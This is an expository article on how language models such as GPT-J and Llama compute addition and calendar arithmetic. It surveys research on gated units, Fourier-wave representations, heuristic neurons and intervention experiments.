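A unit in Llama computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one of them through SiLU (the smooth relative of the ReLU), and multiplies the results. If h is the list of incoming activations, the unit contributes

SiLU(g · h) × (u · h) × d, with SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)),

where g, u and d are lists of weights. The first factor acts as a gate. If u · h is 2, the two factors multiply to 5.7 when g · h is 3, but only to −0.3 when g · h is −3.

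Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, works out what happens if the gate uses a ReLU instead. With one input, the unit is ReLU(Gx + a)·(Ux + b). It outputs zero where the gate is closed, and where the gate is open it outputs

GUx² + (Gb + aU)x + ab.

The network's function then consists of quadratic pieces instead of linear ones. For example, ReLU(x)·(2 − x) is 0 for negative x and 2x − x² for positive x. Quadratic pieces fit smooth curves more efficiently. In Queiruga's construction, doubling the number of units divides the error by eight, while doubling the number of ordinary ReLU units divides it by four. Trained networks came close to both rates on a smooth test curve.

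SiLU removes even the boundaries between quadratic pieces, although the function nearly has them where the gate's sums are large. So we can't fault a smooth description of Llama for rounding off real corners. But a gated unit also differs from a wave, because its output along a straight line typically grows like x² in one direction and fades to zero in the other.

Gating also makes multiplication easy, which was the hard step in ReLU networks. Because SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z, two units with opposite gates can compute an exact product:

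SiLU(z)·y − SiLU(−z)·y = zy.

Eight such units could compute the cosine and sine of the sum of two angles from each angle's cosine and sine, without the integral that Yip and colleagues found. This does not show that Llama's units do so.

### Finding a wave and showing that a model uses it

Researchers usually look for waves by applying a Fourier transform to a model's activations for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In language models, this produces spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 (the period is the number of steps after which a wave repeats). In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found these spikes in every language model they examined, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

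They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to recover each number's last digit. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 on a transformer. It did no better than guessing on an LSTM, an older kind of network, although the LSTM was trained on the same text and had more power at period 10 and its harmonics than the transformer.

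Fu and colleagues prove that such a probe needs Fourier power at the right period, but that no amount of power guarantees that it works. A simple case of their construction represents each number below 100 by the sum of its digits. The Fourier transform then has a peak at period 10, roughly ten times as high as its neighbours. But ten numbers, including 9, 18 and 27, have a digit sum of 9, and each has a different last digit. No classifier could recover the last digit of more than 19 percent of the numbers from this representation.

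A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the wave. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that in a version of Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on arithmetic, the last digits of both inputs are decodable, but the last digit of their sum is nearly absent. To show that a model uses a feature, we have to intervene on its activations. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* reports that small models trained on modular addition could still solve the task when only the average and five Fourier components of a layer's activations were kept. A second intervention showed that the models needed those components.

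In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) intervened in much larger models. They described the activations for a number a with a "generalised helix" made of nine functions: a itself, plus a cosine and a sine at each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. To test this description in GPT-J, they changed the first number in a sum, then inserted the helix's approximation of the activations for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the original answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original number's real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect.

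This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the waves as inputs to addition, but the evidence for how it does the addition is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the model uses the clock algorithm of Nanda and colleagues, because a helix for a + b appears at the final position and also works when inserted. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two inputs, though, and a model could add by some other method and still store the result as a helix. The helix for the sum also worked less well in Llama3.1-8B, which they thought might be due to its gated units.

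The helix does help explain GPT-J's mistakes. About 74 percent of the model's wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. The waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 have the same values at numbers that differ by 10, such as 47 and 57. Only the fourth wave, with period 100, separates these numbers, and a cosine with that period falls only from 1 to 0.81 over ten steps.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual units, mainly in Llama3-8B, and reached a different conclusion. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 units in each of 16 layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. The researchers matched 91 percent of these units to simple rules. A unit might fire when the first number is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder, or when the result lies between 150 and 180. Many of the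 units then slightly raise the scores of answers that fit their rule.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and regard Fourier features as only part of it. When they switched off all the units for one rule, accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 percent. Accuracy on other prompts fell less. They attribute the remaining accuracy partly to the other rules that apply to each prompt. On average, more units applied to prompts the model got wrong than to those it got right, but the units on prompts it got wrong raised the right answer's score slightly less.

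These interventions show that the units matter, but they don't settle whether "rule" is the best description. The labels depend on the inputs that activate a unit most. A unit that follows a cosine with period 10 responds most strongly to one remainder, so it could easily be labeled as a rule about that remainder.

### Months, weekdays and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of waves in Llama. It tests Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month comes six months after August, and similar questions about weekdays and 24-hour time, with offsets of up to two full cycles.

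| Task | Prompts | Accuracy without wrapping round | Accuracy with wrapping round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 288 | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 98 | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 1,152 | 100% | 60.6% |

Llama represents months as points on a circle, but it does not seem to add them as the small networks would. For a cycle of 12, those networks would use waves with periods of 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 or 2. They would also treat December like any other month, whereas Llama makes many more mistakes when the answer passes the end of the year.

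Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to locate the computation. This method looks for a small set of directions in the activations where copying values from one prompt to another changes the answer in a predicted way. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. Just before the gated units of layer 18, copying worked 93 percent of the time for the starting month and 98 percent for the offset. Just after those units, the starting month was much harder to change separately, but copying the result worked 85 percent of the time. The method also gave results at layer 18 for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums such as 6 + 8.

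Layer 18 contains an ordinary sum rather than a position on a circle of months. Probes reliably found such a circle at the final position only in layers 22 to 25. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result for "six months after August" into an addition prompt, Llama tended to answer 14, which is 6 plus August's month number, 8. Across all the months prompts, it produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 percent of the time. It also gave different numbers for prompts with the same month as their answer, such as 3 and 15 for March. A mechanism that added modulo 12 would give the same number for both.

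Copying also worked in the other direction. Copying from 6 + 8 into a months prompt made Llama answer February. When Llama answered a months question incorrectly, the copied result was still the correct sum in 63 percent of cases, so many of its errors come from converting the sum back into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how later layers convert it.

They also trained probes on ordinary addition for every period up to 150 and focused on six that they could recover reliably: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All six divide 100, so waves with these periods have the same values at 14 and 114. This would explain why the copied sums sometimes came out 100 too high.

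The waves clearly influence Llama's answers but don't fully control them. One experiment changed the phases in layer 18 to those of a different sum. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, and changing it to 6 should produce June. On average, the answers moved to the intended targets in all four tasks, although the probes were trained only on ordinary addition. But the waves had to be ten times their natural size, and the method largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January".

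An explanation carried over from the small networks would thus have predicted the wrong periods, because Llama's come from the decimal system rather than the calendar. Fu and colleagues also found that the number base influenced the periods in models they trained only on addition. Probes could recover remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 when numbers were written in base 10, and modulo 3, 5 and 15 when they were written in base 15.

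The results for weekdays are harder to explain. Copying worked best when Monday counted as 5, but changing the phases worked best when Saturday counted as 0. Feucht and colleagues had no good explanation for the second choice, but it is consistent with the first. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, and the three waves they changed for weekdays (periods 2, 5 and 10) have the same values at 0 and 10. It is still unclear why Monday should be 5.

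### The 28 addition units

Feucht and colleagues then found 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the layer's units, whose outputs point largely along the directions that carry the sum. The table shows accuracy when they set either these 28 units or all the others in the layer to zero, for offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 active | Only the 28 removed | Guessing |
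|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

So the 28 units account for most of this layer's contribution to these tasks. But accuracy without them is still well above chance, so the model must also have another way to get the answer. Keeping only the 28 units hurt ordinary addition mostly when both numbers were large, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some units with longer periods.

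The 28 units fall into six groups, one for each period. The units in a group respond periodically to the sum, and their outputs lie mainly in the plane spanned by the cosine and sine directions for that period. Together, a group's outputs point to the angle of the correct sum. For "four hours after 18:00", the groups with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 each point to the angle for 22. The two units with period 2 respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off only those two units moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours.

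For the hours task, 17 of the 28 units have one weighted sum that depends mainly on the starting time and another that depends mainly on the offset, so multiplying the two combines the inputs. In ordinary addition, both weighted sums respond to both numbers. If the two sums were equal, a unit would approximately square that sum when its gate is open, much like the squaring units in Gromov's solution. Feucht and colleagues suggest that multiplication helps to combine the inputs, but unlike Yip and colleagues, they don't derive the sum's waves from the units' weights.

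### Rules or waves

Some evidence fits both the trigonometric account and the heuristics. On integers, a cosine of period 2 takes only the values 1 and −1, so it is equivalent to a rule about odd and even numbers. An answer that is off by 10 could come from a weak wave of period 100 or from rules that get the last digit right and the range wrong.

Longer periods offer better tests. A rule that fires only when the remainder modulo 5 is 0 treats the other four remainders alike, while a cosine that peaks at 0 gives remainders 1 and 4 a higher value than 2 and 3. The outputs would also differ, because five independent rules, one for each remainder, could spread their outputs over four dimensions after we subtract the average, while a single wave needs only two.

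By this standard, waves describe the groups in layer 18 better than independent rules do, because the groups' outputs lie mostly in the expected planes and combine to give the right angle. Independent rules wouldn't need such coordination. A single unit can still look like a rule. For example, one unit with period 5 opens its gate when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its other weighted sum responds when the offset is 1, 6, 11 and so on. Both descriptions of that unit can be right, but only the waves explain how it fits with the rest of its group. This conclusion covers 28 units in one layer, whereas Nikankin and colleagues classified 3,200 units for each operation. Some of those respond to a narrow range of results, a pattern that a few waves describe poorly.

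Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, extended the heuristics account to word problems and Python code. In three Llama-3 models, they found a small set of units that all formats share. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these units' activations from the successful run fixed more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction. This agrees with Feucht and colleagues' view that Llama reuses the same units for different kinds of question. But Naganna and colleagues labelled the units with Nikankin and colleagues' matching procedure, so their results can't show whether those units follow rules or waves.

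*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses a method that could test the rule-based and wave-based explanations of addition against each other. The method is to define the rival explanations before examining the model's internals, then compare how well each predicts the model's answers and the effects of interventions. The paper applies this method to comparing quantities. For addition, a fair comparison would give both explanations the same number of adjustable parameters and test them on sums that neither had been fitted to.

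How well Fourier waves describe addition may also differ between models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) used distributed alignment search to find the directions that control a model's answer, then kept only the 11 that best matched Fourier waves. These directions recovered 84 percent of the full effect on the answer in Llama3.1-8B, but only 23 percent in Gemma4-12B-it, a Google model that handles both text and images. Juan and colleagues conclude that newer multimodal models spread numerical information more widely. The way the models write numbers may also matter. Llama produces any number below 1,000 in one step, while Gemma writes one digit at a time, so Gemma was about to produce only the first digit when the effect was measured.
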